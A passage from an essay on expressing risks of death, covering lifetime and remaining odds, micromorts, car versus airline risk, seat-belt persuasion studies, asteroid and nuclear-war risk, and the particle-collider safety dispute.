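The rest of the life table changes too. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports provisionally that the overall age-adjusted death rate fell by another 4.6 percent in 2025, to the lowest level recorded in the country. Lower death rates do not reduce every lifetime risk, because the lifetime risks of all causes must add up to 100 percent. A cure for cancer would raise the lifetime risk of dying of heart disease, even if no one's heart became less healthy, because some people who would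 have died of cancer would die of heart disease instead.

Lifetime risk is a poor measure of whether a danger is growing, because it also depends on how many people survive other causes. The death rate at a given age does not depend on this, so it is a more direct measure.

### Differences between groups and places

Sehgal also calculated lifetime risks by sex, race and state. Mississippians have a 1 in 57 lifetime risk of dying in a crash and New Yorkers 1 in 239, compared with 1 in 109 nationally. Among the groups by sex and race, Native American men have the highest risk, at 1 in 77, and Asian American women have the lowest, at 1 in 291.

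The risks from other causes vary even more. The lifetime risk of a fatal overdose is 1 in 28 in West Virginia and 1 in 196 in South Dakota. The lifetime risk of being shot dead, by oneself or someone else, is 1 in 38 for Black men and 1 in 1,225 for Asian American women. Nationally, the risk is 1 in 108 for guns and 1 in 109 for car crashes, but Black men are much more likely to be shot dead than the average American is to die in a car crash.

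The state figures describe someone who spends a whole life under one state's death rates, which many people do not. Like the Council's odds, they are averages, so a New Yorker who commutes long distances by motorcycle probably faces a higher risk than 1 in 239.

Separate life tables for each sex also improve on the previous section's estimates, which assumed a 79-year lifespan for everyone. The lifetime risk of dying in a crash changes from 1 in 75 to about 1 in 78 for males, who live less than 79 years on average, and from 1 in 202 to about 1 in 194 for females, who live longer.

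### The risk that remains at 30 or 70

Lifetime odds are counted from birth, but an adult has already survived part of the risk, so the useful figure is the remaining risk. It is the sum of expected deaths from the person's present age onward, divided by the number of people still alive at that age instead of the number born. Wilmoth used this calculation for girls who had reached 15.

At age 30, the life table has 98,027 survivors, of whom about 656 will die in a crash. This gives a remaining risk of about 1 in 150.

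| Age reached | People still alive out of 100,000 | Crash deaths still to come | Remaining lifetime risk of a fatal crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 902 | 1 in 111 |
| 30 | 98,027 | 656 | 1 in 150 |
| 50 | 93,763 | 395 | 1 in 237 |
| 70 | 78,082 | 177 | 1 in 440 |

A 70-year-old has a quarter of a newborn's lifetime risk of dying in a crash because they have fewer years left, 16.0 on average. Their lower lifetime risk doesn't reflect safer travel, since the yearly crash death rate for people aged 70 and over is 13.6 per 100,000, higher than the average for the whole population.

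Much of the danger from heart disease comes late in life, so the remaining lifetime risk of dying from it is slightly higher at 65 (about 1 in 4.2) than at birth (about 1 in 4.4). On the federal count, the risk of dying in a crash falls from 1 in 111 at birth to about 1 in 370 at 65. A newborn is therefore about 25 times as likely to die of heart disease as in a crash, and a 65-year-old is nearly 90 times as likely. For an older audience, the lifetime crash risk at birth is much too large a benchmark.

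### How the period changes which cause comes first

The ranking of causes also depends on how many years ahead the calculation covers. The next table divides the 2024 life table's deaths in each age band among causes in the same proportions as the actual deaths in that band. Accidental injury includes car crashes, falls and accidental overdoses.

| Chance of dying from the cause | Accidental injury | Cancer | Heart disease |
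|---|---|---|---|
| Between birth and age 45 | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Between birth and age 55 | 2.0% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Between birth and age 65 | 2.6% | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| Over a whole lifetime | 5.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% |

Accidents are the leading cause of death up to age 55, cancer has overtaken them by 65, and heart disease comes first over a lifetime. The lifetime row is less certain than the others because the CDC table puts everyone aged 65 and over in one group. Finer age bands would probably widen the lead of heart disease over cancer, since heart disease's share of deaths grows after 65 while cancer's shrinks.

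The most likely cause of death also changes over a shorter period, and depends on the person's current age. Among Americans aged 35 to 44 in 2024, accidents killed 29,138 people, about two and a half times as many as either heart disease or cancer. Among those aged 45 to 54, cancer killed the most people, 32,451, followed by heart disease and then accidents. Someone turning 35 is most likely to die of heart disease eventually, but if they die within ten years, the most likely cause is an accident. A claim about the most likely cause of death within a few years, such as those made about AI, has to be compared with the risks from other causes over the same years for someone of the listener's age.

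## The same risk per trip, per year and per lifetime

Calculating a lifetime risk requires a life table if the risk changes a lot with age. If a person faces a hazard repeatedly and the risk stays about the same each time, a shorter calculation is enough, and it can also convert a lifetime risk into a risk per trip.

### From one trip to 40,000

The best-known example is *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1978), which estimated that about 1 in every 3.5 million car trips ended in a death. A 1969 federal travel survey counted 163 billion car trips a year, or about 800 per American, which comes to 40,000 over fifty years.

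If p is the chance of dying on one trip, the chance of surviving it is 1 − p. A person who is alive after n trips has survived every one of them, which has a chance of (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of dying on one of the trips is whatever remains:

chance over n exposures = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 in 3.5 million and n is 40,000, the result is 0.0114, or 1 in 88, which Slovic and colleagues rounded to 0.01.

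When the total is small, multiplying n by p gives almost the same answer. The next table compares the two methods. Its flood example comes from *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985). A "disabling" injury is one that lasts beyond the day of the accident.

| Hazard | Chance per exposure | Exposures | n × p | Exact formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
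| Death in a car | 1 in 3.5 million | 40,000 trips | 1.14% | 1.14% |
| "100-year" flood | 1 in 100 | 25 years | 25% | 22% |
| Disabling injury in a car | 1 in 100,000 | 40,000 trips | 40% | 33% |

Multiplying overstates the chance because it counts someone who suffers two injuries as two people. It overstates by a fraction of roughly np/2, which is about half a percent for deaths and 20 percent for injuries. Over 120,000 trips, multiplying gives an impossible 120 percent chance of injury, while the exact formula gives 70 percent.

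The National Safety Council calculates lifetime odds with the np shortcut, counting years instead of trips. For 2024 crash deaths, the shortcut gives 1 in 100.6 and the exact formula gives 1 in 101.1.

Both methods assume that exposures are similar and independent. When the total risk is small, differences between trips have little effect on the result, because the risks simply add up, even if a drunken drive home adds more than a trip to the shops. Differences between people can matter more. Suppose a tenth of drivers ran all the risk of injury. Each of them would face a 1 in 10,000 chance per trip, and 98 percent of them would be injured within 40,000 trips. Injured drivers would then make up only about 10 percent of all drivers, compared with 33 percent in the table. If the risk of death were concentrated in the same way, the figure for deaths would fall only from 1.14 to 1.08 percent.

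The exposure also has to recur. An event that can happen at most once has no n to put into the formula.

### A published sum that does not add up

*Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity* (Allman, 1985) describes the seat-belt research for a general audience. It puts the chance of dying on any one car trip at about 1 in 4 million, quotes Slovic as saying that people make about 50,000 trips in a lifetime, and reports that about 1 in 140 people die in a car accident.

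At a risk of 1 in 4 million per trip, 50,000 trips give a lifetime risk of 1 in 80. A lifetime risk of 1 in 140 would require either a risk per trip of 1 in 7 million or fewer than 29,000 trips.

The original figures were 1 in 3.5 million and 40,000 trips, and Slovic and colleagues repeated both in their 1985 paper. Allman's figures are both higher, but the changes nearly cancel out, giving a lifetime risk of 1 in 80 instead of the original 1 in 88. The article's claim that one person in three suffers a disabling injury matches 40,000 trips, since 50,000 would give 39 percent.

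As a separate check, Allman's article says that nearly 45,000 people died in car crashes the year before. With a population of about 236 million and a life expectancy of about 75, the Council's formula gives a lifetime risk of roughly 1 in 70. So 1 in 140 is almost certainly the wrong number, though it is unclear where it came from.

When an account gives a risk per exposure, a number of exposures and a lifetime risk, multiplying the first two should give roughly the third. If it doesn't, at least one of the three is wrong, and finding out which requires outside data.

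### Micromorts

Chances such as 1 in 3.5 million are hard to compare at a glance. Ronald Howard, a decision analyst at Stanford University, introduced a unit for them, the *micromort*, equal to a one-in-a-million chance of death. A car trip in the 1970s carried a risk of 0.29 micromorts. The average American's chance of dying from any cause on a given day in 2024 was about 25 micromorts.

The Council's figure of 42,789 motor vehicle deaths in 2024 equals 126 micromorts per American. Excluding the roughly 8,750 pedestrians leaves 100 micromorts for a year of road travel, which still includes cyclists and motorcyclists. If Americans still make 800 car trips a year, each trip carries about 0.13 micromorts, less than half the 1970s figure. The death rate per mile has fallen by a similar proportion, from 3.31 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1976 to 1.30 in 2024.

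Airline risk has to be averaged over a longer period, because a single crash can dominate one year's total. From 2016 to 2025, 66 people died in accidents aboard US passenger airlines, not counting small commuter planes, and 64 of them died in the collision near Washington in January 2025. The airlines carried very roughly 8 billion passengers over those ten years, so the risk per flight was about 0.008 micromorts.

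| Exposure | Micromorts | Chance of death |
|---|---|---|
| One airline flight, 2016–2025 | 0.008 | 1 in 120 million |
| One car trip, 2024 | 0.13 | 1 in 8 million |
| One car trip, 1970s | 0.29 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| A year of road travel, 2024 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| A lifetime of crash risk, including as a pedestrian | 9,900 | 1 in 101 |

Micromorts can be added as long as the total stays small, which makes them convenient for combining the risks of a day or a holiday. They leave out injuries and count a death at 20 the same as a death at 90.

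### Cars and planes per mile, per hour and per trip

Flying is far safer than driving in the United States, but how much safer depends on the unit. The table below assumes 1.5 people in each road vehicle, average speeds of 30 miles an hour by road and 450 by air, and 9 trillion passenger miles flown in the ten years. These are round numbers, so the ratios are only approximate.

| Unit of exposure | Car (micromorts) | Airline (micromorts) | Car risk divided by airline risk |
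|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | 6.9 | 0.007 | about 900 |
| One hour | 0.2 | 0.003 | about 60 |
| One trip | 0.13 | 0.008 | about 15 |

The gap is smaller per trip than per mile because the per-mile rate divides risk by distance, and the average flight covers more than 1,000 miles while the average car trip covers fewer than 20.

On current US figures the order is the same in all three rows, but different figures could change it in some rows and not others. If airlines were 20 times as deadly as they are now, a flight would be more dangerous than a car trip, but flying would still be about three times as safe as driving per hour and nearly 50 times as safe per mile. A defender and a critic of airlines could then reach opposite conclusions from correct figures.

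None of the three rows quite fits a traveller choosing how to make a particular journey, who needs to compare the total risk of each option. At the average rate, driving 600 miles carries about 4 micromorts. Flying the same distance carries about 0.3, of which the flight itself accounts for 0.008 and the rest comes from driving 40 miles to and from the airports. A sober driver on a motorway runs less than the average risk per mile, so the real gap is probably smaller, but flying is still much safer.

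Distance is also a poor guide to the danger of a flight, because much of that danger comes at take-off and landing. Two short flights are riskier than one long flight covering the same total distance. Distance works much better for cars, which is why safety comparisons between driverless cars and human drivers use miles.

### Averages over people who are not exposed

The Council's averages include people who never take part in an activity, as critics of its opioid headlines pointed out. If only some people are exposed to a hazard,

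average risk = share of people exposed × risk among those exposed

A low average can therefore mean that an activity is safe, or that few people do it. For flying, the difference is large.

The Council's last published figure for airplane passengers, 1 in 188,364 for 2017, implies about 22 deaths. Nobody died in an accident aboard a US passenger airline that year, so those deaths presumably happened in private and charter planes. The figure is therefore almost no help in judging the risk to someone who flies only on airlines.

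A frequent flier can estimate their own risk better by starting from the risk per flight. At 0.008 micromorts per flight, 100 flights a year for 40 years add up to about 32 micromorts, or a 1 in 31,000 chance of dying. The average American boards between two and three flights a year, so their lifetime risk is roughly 1 in 600,000. Even the frequent flier's total is about the same as the average American's risk of dying on the road in four months.

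### Whether a lifetime figure changes minds

Slovic and colleagues calculated the lifetime risk of driving because few Americans in the 1970s wore seat belts. Each safe trip without a belt reinforced the habit, and a risk of 1 in 3.5 million per trip seemed too small to think about. The researchers suspected that people would take a lifetime risk of 1 in 100 more seriously.

They tested the idea on 79 people, mostly students, who had answered an advertisement in the University of Oregon's newspaper. One group read the chances of death and injury for a single trip, and the other, the lifetime group, read them for 40,000 trips. In the single-trip group, 10 percent expected to change how often they wore a belt, while 39 percent of the lifetime group expected to wear one more. In the single-trip group, 54 percent supported a law requiring belts or air bags, compared with 78 percent in the lifetime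 group.

The groups also read different advice. The single-trip group read that belts were "just not necessary", while the lifetime group read that wearing them was "quite important", so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the figures from the effect of the advice. It also measured only what people said they would do.

In a larger study for the US Department of Transportation, *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials for Increasing Use* (1982), Schwalm and Slovic looked at what people did. They assigned 285 young drivers at random to eight groups. Four groups each saw or heard one version of a message saying that Americans make more than 45,000 car trips in a lifetime and that one in three will suffer a serious injury. A fifth group got all four versions and was paid two dollars a call to telephone 16 times over the next month and hear the message again. The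 other three groups saw an ordinary seat-belt film, a film about drunk driving, or nothing.

A parking attendant secretly noted whether drivers were wearing seat belts as they arrived and left, on a first visit and again a month later. Belt use rose from 14.4 percent at the first arrival to 28.5 percent at the last departure. But the largest rise, from 5.9 to 30.3 percent, was in the group that had received no message. Each group had about 35 people, so this was an increase from roughly two people to ten. Schwalm and Slovic therefore did not attribute the increase to the messages. They suggested that drivers may have guessed what the attendant was doing, or that answering questions about crashes had made them think about the risk.

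A researcher who relied only on the questionnaires would have called the campaign a success. In the group that telephoned, 31 percent reported wearing belts more often after a month, compared with 6 percent in the group with no message.

Later accounts of this result conflict. Allman wrote that belt use did not increase and quoted Slovic calling the effort "one more flop", but Slovic and colleagues wrote in 1985 that the study suggests lifetime messages can increase belt use. Neither account is right. Belt use did rise, but as far as anyone could tell, the messages didn't cause it. Slovic had apparently given up on persuasion by then, since he had published *Only new laws will spur seat-belt use* (1985) in the *Wall Street Journal* that January.

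It is debatable whether the lifetime figure should change anyone's mind, because 40,000 trips multiply the effort of buckling up as well as the danger. Suppose that fastening a belt takes five seconds, that belts prevent half of deaths, and that each person killed in a crash loses 40 years of life. Over a lifetime, 56 hours of buckling up then saves about 2,000 hours of life on average. On one trip, five seconds saves about three minutes. The ratio is about 36 to 1 either way, so the belt is well worth wearing. The single-trip figure misleads only people who round the benefit down to nothing but still count the effort.

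### Why "1 in N" looks larger

The way a chance is written also affects how large it seems, even when the period and the exposure stay the same. Pighin, Savadori and colleagues, in *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities* (2011), asked 63 women in an Italian maternity ward to imagine a trip to Kenya. Some read that the risk of catching malaria was 1 in 200, and others read the same risk written as 5 in 1,000. On scales from 1 to 7, the women who read 1 in 200 rated the probability at 3.8 and their worry at 5.2 on average. Those who read 5 in 1,000 gave average ratings of 3.1 and 4.2. Both groups rated malaria itself as equally severe.

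The effect seems to depend on the numerator being 1, because people gave similar ratings to 3 in 48 and 10 in 160, which are the same chance. Asking people to imagine drawing a red ball from a jar did not remove the effect, but showing them a picture with one icon for each person did.

Later work found a smaller effect. *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon* (Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues, 2014) reports five replications, three of which found no statistically significant effect. Pooling these with the earlier experiments gave 11 comparisons covering 1,131 people and an average difference of 0.42 standard deviations, or roughly half a point on the malaria scale. People who were good with numbers were no less prone to the effect.

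The wording of a chance can also affect choices about real money. In *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices* (2023), Pighin, Bogani and colleagues gave people £1 and let them either give up 5 pence or take a 5 percent chance of losing the whole pound. Fewer people gambled when the chance was given as "1 in 20" than as "5 in 100". The difference persisted when the certain loss rose to 6 pence, which made the gamble the better deal on average, but disappeared at 7 pence. This suggests the wording matters mainly when a decision is close.

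There is less evidence about everyday behaviour. A systematic review by Ancker, Benda and colleagues, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (2025), found far stronger evidence that numbers change perceptions than that they change health behaviour. The evidence from the seat-belt studies has the same weakness.

Every row of the Council's list uses "1 in N", so the format shouldn't favour one cause over another. But people usually state the chance of an AI catastrophe as a percentage, and the experiments suggest that a car-crash risk of "1 in 101" will seem somewhat larger beside that percentage than "about 1 percent" would. This effect may not extend to chances as small as 1 in 3.5 million, since *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (2021) found signs that it weakens around 1 in 1,000.

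### Choosing a unit

A person deciding about one journey needs the door-to-door risk of that journey, and micromorts are convenient for this. Someone deciding on a habit, such as wearing a seat belt or commuting by motorcycle, should add up the risk, benefits and other drawbacks over the years the habit will last. Per-mile rates are best for comparing vehicles or drivers on similar roads. A government deciding where to spend money on safety needs the yearly number of deaths, because a large risk to very few people may kill fewer people than a small risk to everyone.

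A writer can state the period and the people covered in one short sentence, whichever unit they use. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write medical decision aids, recommends wording such as "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes".

A warning about the next three years is best compared with the risk of dying in a car crash over three years. For the average American, that risk is 377 micromorts, or 1 in 2,650, which is about a twenty-sixth of the lifetime risk of 1 in 101.

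## One-off catastrophes and the chance that they kill you

An asteroid impact or a nuclear war may happen once in a lifetime or never. People usually quote the chance that such an event happens, which can be far higher than the chance that it kills a given person.

In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) charted the chance that an event happens at all alongside the chance that one happens to a given person. They found that an asteroid at least 140 metres wide is more likely to hit Earth during an average lifetime than lightning is to strike a given person. Over 71 years, the world's average life expectancy, their figures give about 1 in 155 for the impact and 1 in 16,000 for the lightning strike.

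For any one person, though, lightning may be the greater danger. Suppose the asteroid killed 100,000 of the world's 8.1 billion people. Each person's chance of being among the dead would be 1 in 81,000, and the lifetime risk of dying this way would be 1 in 155 multiplied by 1 in 81,000, or about 1 in 12.5 million. Lightning kills roughly a tenth of the people it strikes, so the lifetime risk of dying from it is about 1 in 163,000. Nugent and colleagues, who acknowledge the difference, wrote for people who want to know whether an impact will happen anywhere on Earth in their lifetime.

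### Two factors

To compare a one-off event with lifetime odds, multiply two chances:

personal risk = chance that the event happens while you are alive × chance that you die if it does

The best-known example is an assessment of asteroid impacts that the planetary scientists Clark Chapman and David Morrison published in *Nature* in 1994. They set out much of the same reasoning with Paul Slovic, the psychologist behind the seat-belt studies, in a chapter in *The Impact Hazard* (Morrison, Chapman and Slovic, 1993).

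Morrison and colleagues defined a global catastrophe as an impact that kills more than a quarter of humanity. Most of the deaths would be from hunger, because dust in the stratosphere would dim the sun and cool the surface by a few degrees for months. Crops would fail around the world, and few countries store a year's food. They estimated that this would take an explosion equal to about 500,000 megatons of TNT, from an asteroid somewhat under two kilometres wide. Crater counts on the Moon suggest that an impact at least this large happens about once every 500,000 years.

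Over a life of 79 years, the risk is therefore

79/500,000 × 1/4 = about 1 in 25,000

The next table does the same for a smaller and a larger impact, using the chapter's figures and a world population of 5 billion. For the smallest impact, it uses 300 years for the chapter's "every few centuries."

| Impact | Average interval | Chance of dying if it happens | Risk over 79 years |
|---|---|---|---|
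| Like the one over Tunguska, Siberia, in 1908 | 300 years | 1 in 360,000 | 1 in 1.4 million |
| Just large enough for a global catastrophe | 500,000 years | 1 in 4 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Like the one that killed the dinosaurs | 100 million years | nearly certain | 1 in 1.3 million |

A person is about as likely to die from the smallest impacts as from the largest, because the smallest kill so few people and the largest are so rare. Most of the danger comes from impacts just above the threshold for a global catastrophe.

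Morrison and colleagues also counted tsunamis from ocean impacts, which brought their estimate of the lifetime risk to 1 in 20,000. They gave a range from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100,000 because the energy needed for a global catastrophe could be ten times higher or lower than they assumed. Ball covered the *Nature* paper for the *Independent* in *Beware bolts from the blue*, telling readers that they were as likely to die in an impact as in a plane crash. The 1 in 25,000 risk is about 250 times smaller than the 1 in 101 risk of dying in a motor vehicle crash.

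### How sky surveys changed the estimate

By the end of 1992, astronomers had catalogued 163 asteroids that cross Earth's orbit, but had found fewer than a tenth of the Earth-crossing asteroids about a kilometre wide. *The hazard of near-Earth asteroid impacts on earth* (Chapman, 2004) reported more than 2,500 known near-Earth asteroids of all sizes, including well over half of an estimated 1,100 wider than a kilometre.

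These discoveries have barely changed the estimated rate of impacts. An estimate from 1958 was one impact every 22,000 years, and in two of the most recent studies it is one every 25,000. Nugent and colleagues found a higher rate. They simulated the orbits of five million asteroids for 150 years, and three hit Earth. Applying that rate to an estimated 22,800 real asteroids of 140 metres or more gives one impact about every 11,000 years, though one more or one fewer hit in the simulation would change the rate by a third.

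The risk to people alive today has fallen much more than the rate has. Once astronomers show that an asteroid will miss Earth, it no longer adds to the risk over the period their calculations cover. No known asteroid has a meaningful chance of hitting Earth, and Nugent and colleagues say that discoveries have arguably removed 38 to 55 percent of the risk from objects over 140 metres. The lifetime risk of 1 in 25,000 comes from larger asteroids, and ruling out half of them would reduce it to about 1 in 50,000.

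Cataloguing asteroids can't remove all of the risk from impacts, because long-period comets arrive from the outer solar system with little warning. Morrison and colleagues thought these comets hit Earth less than a quarter as often as asteroids of the same energy. If they hit nearly a quarter as often and are as deadly, they make up about a fifth of the total risk, and a complete catalogue of asteroids would still leave a lifetime risk of around 1 in 125,000.

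### When an annual chance does not compound

The first factor in the formula is a chance over a lifetime, but forecasters often give a chance per year. For example, Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* combines historical evidence, expert views and forecasts to estimate a 1.1 percent chance of nuclear war each year. Compounding that gives a 58 percent chance over a 79-year lifetime.

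*A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against this step. A fair coin has the same chance of heads on every toss, whatever the earlier results. A forecaster who gives nuclear war a 1 percent chance this year usually doesn't know the underlying rate, and the 1 percent is an average of several possible rates.

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the true risk is 2 percent a year and a 50 percent chance that it is zero. The risk in the first year is 1 percent. Over 50 years, the chance of war is

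0.5 × (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) + 0.5 × 0 = 32 percent

Compounding a 1 percent annual risk over 50 years gives 39 percent. The gap arises because each peaceful year makes it more likely that the risk is zero, which lowers the forecast for the next year.

| Years | Chance of war, rate uncertain | Chance of war, compounding 1% | Risk in the following year if there has been no war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 10% | 0.90% |
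| 50 | 32% | 39% | 0.53% |
| 100 | 43% | 63% | 0.23% |
| 200 | 49% | 87% | 0.03% |

The uncertain forecast can never exceed 50 percent, however long the period, because there is an even chance that war is impossible.

A more realistic forecaster would spread the uncertainty over many possible rates. A simple choice is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 99, which treats lower rates as more plausible and averages 1 percent. The chance of war within n years is then n/(n + 99), or 50 percent over a century. As long as the true rate stays constant, compounding a given first-year risk always gives the highest long-range estimate. A reader of the forum post suspected that many published long-range estimates are too high because people may have compounded short-range ones to get them.

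The correction matters less when the total is small. For asteroids it is negligible, because even the higher rates leave almost no chance of an impact in 79 years. The argument also assumes that the underlying rate stays the same. If the danger rises and falls with politics, decades without a nuclear war are only weak evidence about the danger during a new arms race.

A person's risk of dying in a war is the chance that the war happens multiplied by the chance that it kills them. The beta distribution gives a 44 percent chance of war over 79 years. If the war killed one in ten of a country's people, a newborn there would have a lifetime risk of about 4 percent, roughly four times an American's risk of dying in a car crash. If it killed one in a hundred, the risk would be about 0.4 percent, which is below the crash risk.

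### Danger concentrated in a few years

*State vs step risk*, an entry in the same forum's reference wiki, calls a danger a step risk if it comes mainly from passing through a change, such as the introduction of a new technology. It cites AI as perhaps the clearest example. A state risk, such as an asteroid impact, lasts as long as people remain in a given situation, so the total risk grows with time.

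Suppose a transition carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, spread evenly over the next five years, and no danger afterwards. The annual risk is about 2.1 percent during those five years. Compounding that over 79 years gives 81 percent, which is eight times too high. Spreading the 10 percent over 79 years instead understates the risk in the five dangerous years, putting it at only about 0.6 percent.

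Comparing a per-transition risk of catastrophe with a lifetime risk of death also requires the chance that the transition happens during a person's life and the share of people the catastrophe would kill. If the transition is certain to happen during a person's life and the catastrophe would kill half of humanity, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe means a 5 percent chance of death. If the transition has an even chance of happening in that person's lifetime, the risk is 2.5 percent.

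Delay also affects the two types of risk differently. Staying longer in a dangerous state adds risk. Postponing a dangerous step may raise the risk, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on what people do with the extra time. Many dangers combine both. For example, the invention of nuclear weapons was a dangerous step, and the weapons have been a continuing danger ever since.

### Fifty scattered deaths or one neighbourhood

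The calculations so far have measured *individual risk*, the chance that a given person dies. *Societal risk* is the chance that a single event kills many people. Two hazards with the same expected number of deaths can differ greatly in both.

In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, Sandman (2016), a specialist in how people respond to risk, repeats an example he first published in 1987. Hazard A kills 50 anonymous people a year across the country. Hazard B has a one in ten chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 people at some point in the next decade. Hazard B's expected deaths are 0.1 × 5,000 = 500 over ten years, or 50 a year, the same as Hazard A's. Sandman thinks people would probably accept Hazard A but certainly not Hazard B.

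The case for treating the hazards alike is that a death is as bad for the victim in a scattered accident as in a disaster. If the money needed to remove Hazard B could instead prevent 60 scattered deaths a year, spending it on Hazard B would result in ten more deaths a year on average. Morrison and colleagues note that experts' judgments of risk closely follow expected annual deaths, while other people also consider dread, control, the potential for catastrophe and the threat to future generations.

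Public reactions to large disasters are also inconsistent. Sandman points out that people fear plane crashes more than car crashes but mostly ignore the possibility of human extinction. Some ignore it because they feel helpless or not responsible, and others because they round a very small chance down to zero. It would be hard to build a consistent safety policy on these reactions.

One better reason to treat Hazard B as worse is fairness to the residents. Each of them has a 1 in 10 chance of dying within the decade, or about 1 in 100 a year. With 340 million Americans sharing Hazard A, each person's risk is about 1 in 7 million a year. Sandman's two hazards therefore differ both in whether people die together and in how unequally they share the risk. A third hazard, certain to kill 500 of the same 5,000 residents one by one over ten years, would separate these differences. Each resident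 would again have a 1 in 10 chance of dying, and surely few people would find this hazard acceptable either. Much of the objection to Hazard B is therefore probably about the unequal burden.

The size of a disaster can also matter. A neighbourhood that loses 500 people can still support the bereaved and keep its schools open, but one that loses everybody cannot. Morrison and colleagues considered whether mass starvation in a global catastrophe might bring down economic and political systems, which would cause more deaths and make recovery harder. Nugent and colleagues warn that averaging over all impacts can hide the rare ones with global effects.

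Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, turns this into the general principle that N deaths harm society at least N times as much as one death. Kent supports it by analogy with insurance, which people buy because a large loss hurts more than many small ones adding up to the same amount. The analogy is weaker for lives than for money, because a person who has already lost most of their savings feels the next loss more, but the thousandth victim of a disaster loses no more than the first. The principle is more convincing when a disaster also destroys something that the survivors need, or when it leaves no survivors.

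### The collider dispute

Kent was writing about an experiment that, in the worst imaginable case, could have killed everyone. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which would smash gold nuclei together. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal history of collider disputes, the physicist Frank Wilczek wrote that it was "speculative but quite respectable" to think collisions might produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of an unfamiliar form of matter. A stable strangelet with a negative charge could in theory attract and absorb ordinary nuclei, growing until it consumed the planet. Wilczek thought such a disaster was not plausible, but the press took up the idea.

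Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, used cosmic rays as a natural version of the experiment. Cosmic rays include heavy nuclei, which sometimes collide head-on in space. Any dangerous strangelets made in these collisions would collect in newly forming stars and eventually destroy those stars, probably in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, so such strangelets must be very rare. This put the upper limit on the risk at 2 in 100 million over the collider's planned ten years. Dar and colleagues called this limit "safe and stringent" and concluded that the collider could run safely for 500 million years.

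Kent multiplied the limit by the world's population, then 6 billion, which gave up to 120 expected deaths. He argued that no government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people, and that a risk with the same expected toll was at least as bad. The claim about 500 million years was also wrong, because if the true risk were at this limit, the chance of destroying the Earth over that time would be about 63 percent. A Brookhaven committee that included Wilczek had derived its own limits from the survival of the Moon. The weakest one in its revised report, 1 in 100,000, allowed up to 60,000 expected deaths.

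For comparison, Kent used British rules for nuclear waste, which called for reducing a risk until it was below 1 in a million a year, typically for events that would kill fewer than ten people. Keeping expected deaths equally low for an event that kills everyone would require a risk well below 1 in 10¹⁵ a year. Kent put future generations very roughly at 10¹⁷ lives, and counting them too would lower the limit to 1 in 10²² a year.

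For an individual, the physicists' limit of 2 in 100 million over ten years is a risk of 0.02 micromorts, about a sixth of the risk of a single car trip. A risk too small for any one person to worry about can still be a serious matter for a government when 6 billion people share it and would all die together.

De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population, in a response Kent quotes from *New Scientist*. The Brookhaven committee (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues) gave a fuller answer in its revised report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. According to Kent, the committee had written in the first version that a limit of 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". In the revised version, it left out such comments and declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable.

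Jaffe and colleagues argue from physics instead. A disaster would require strange matter to be stable in bulk, small strangelets to last long enough to be dangerous, their charge to be negative, and the collider to be able to make them. They considered each of these unlikely and knew of no plausible reason to expect the last two. They also objected to worst-case limits, because "no limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions". Under assumptions they found more reasonable, the supernova argument puts the chance of disaster at no more than about 1 in 10²¹. Multiplying that limit by 6 billion people gives six trillionths of an expected death.

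Kent accepts that all these figures are upper limits and that the true risk may be zero. The 120 deaths are therefore the maximum consistent with the supernova argument, not a forecast. Kent objects to treating the limit alone as proof of safety.

CERN, the European physics laboratory, faced the same question before it opened the more powerful Large Hadron Collider. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that cosmic rays striking Earth had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 of the collider's planned research programmes. By Kent's reasoning, Earth's survival is not enough evidence of safety, because it is compatible with a risk of around 1 in 100,000 from the next programme, or tens of thousands of expected deaths. But Ellis and colleagues also counted cosmic-ray collisions with stars throughout the visible universe, which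 raises the total to about 10³¹ programmes. If those collisions are a fair comparison, the resulting upper limit on the risk is far below even Kent's strictest standard.

The comparison's one weak point is that cosmic rays tend to produce fast-moving particles that might pass straight through the Earth, while some particles from a collider could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues reply that white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop the fast particles, still exist. They found "no basis for any conceivable threat".

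The remaining risk is that the reasoning contains a mistake. In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent called even a one-in-a-million probability of error "far from negligible" when the possible outcome is a global catastrophe. Jaffe and colleagues reply that several independent arguments would all have to be wrong at once, but they don't estimate the probability of that. Kent was right that the original limits could not establish safety by themselves, and the committee largely conceded this in its revisions. Kent did not show, or claim to show, that the collider was dangerous.

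## Counted deaths and judged probabilities

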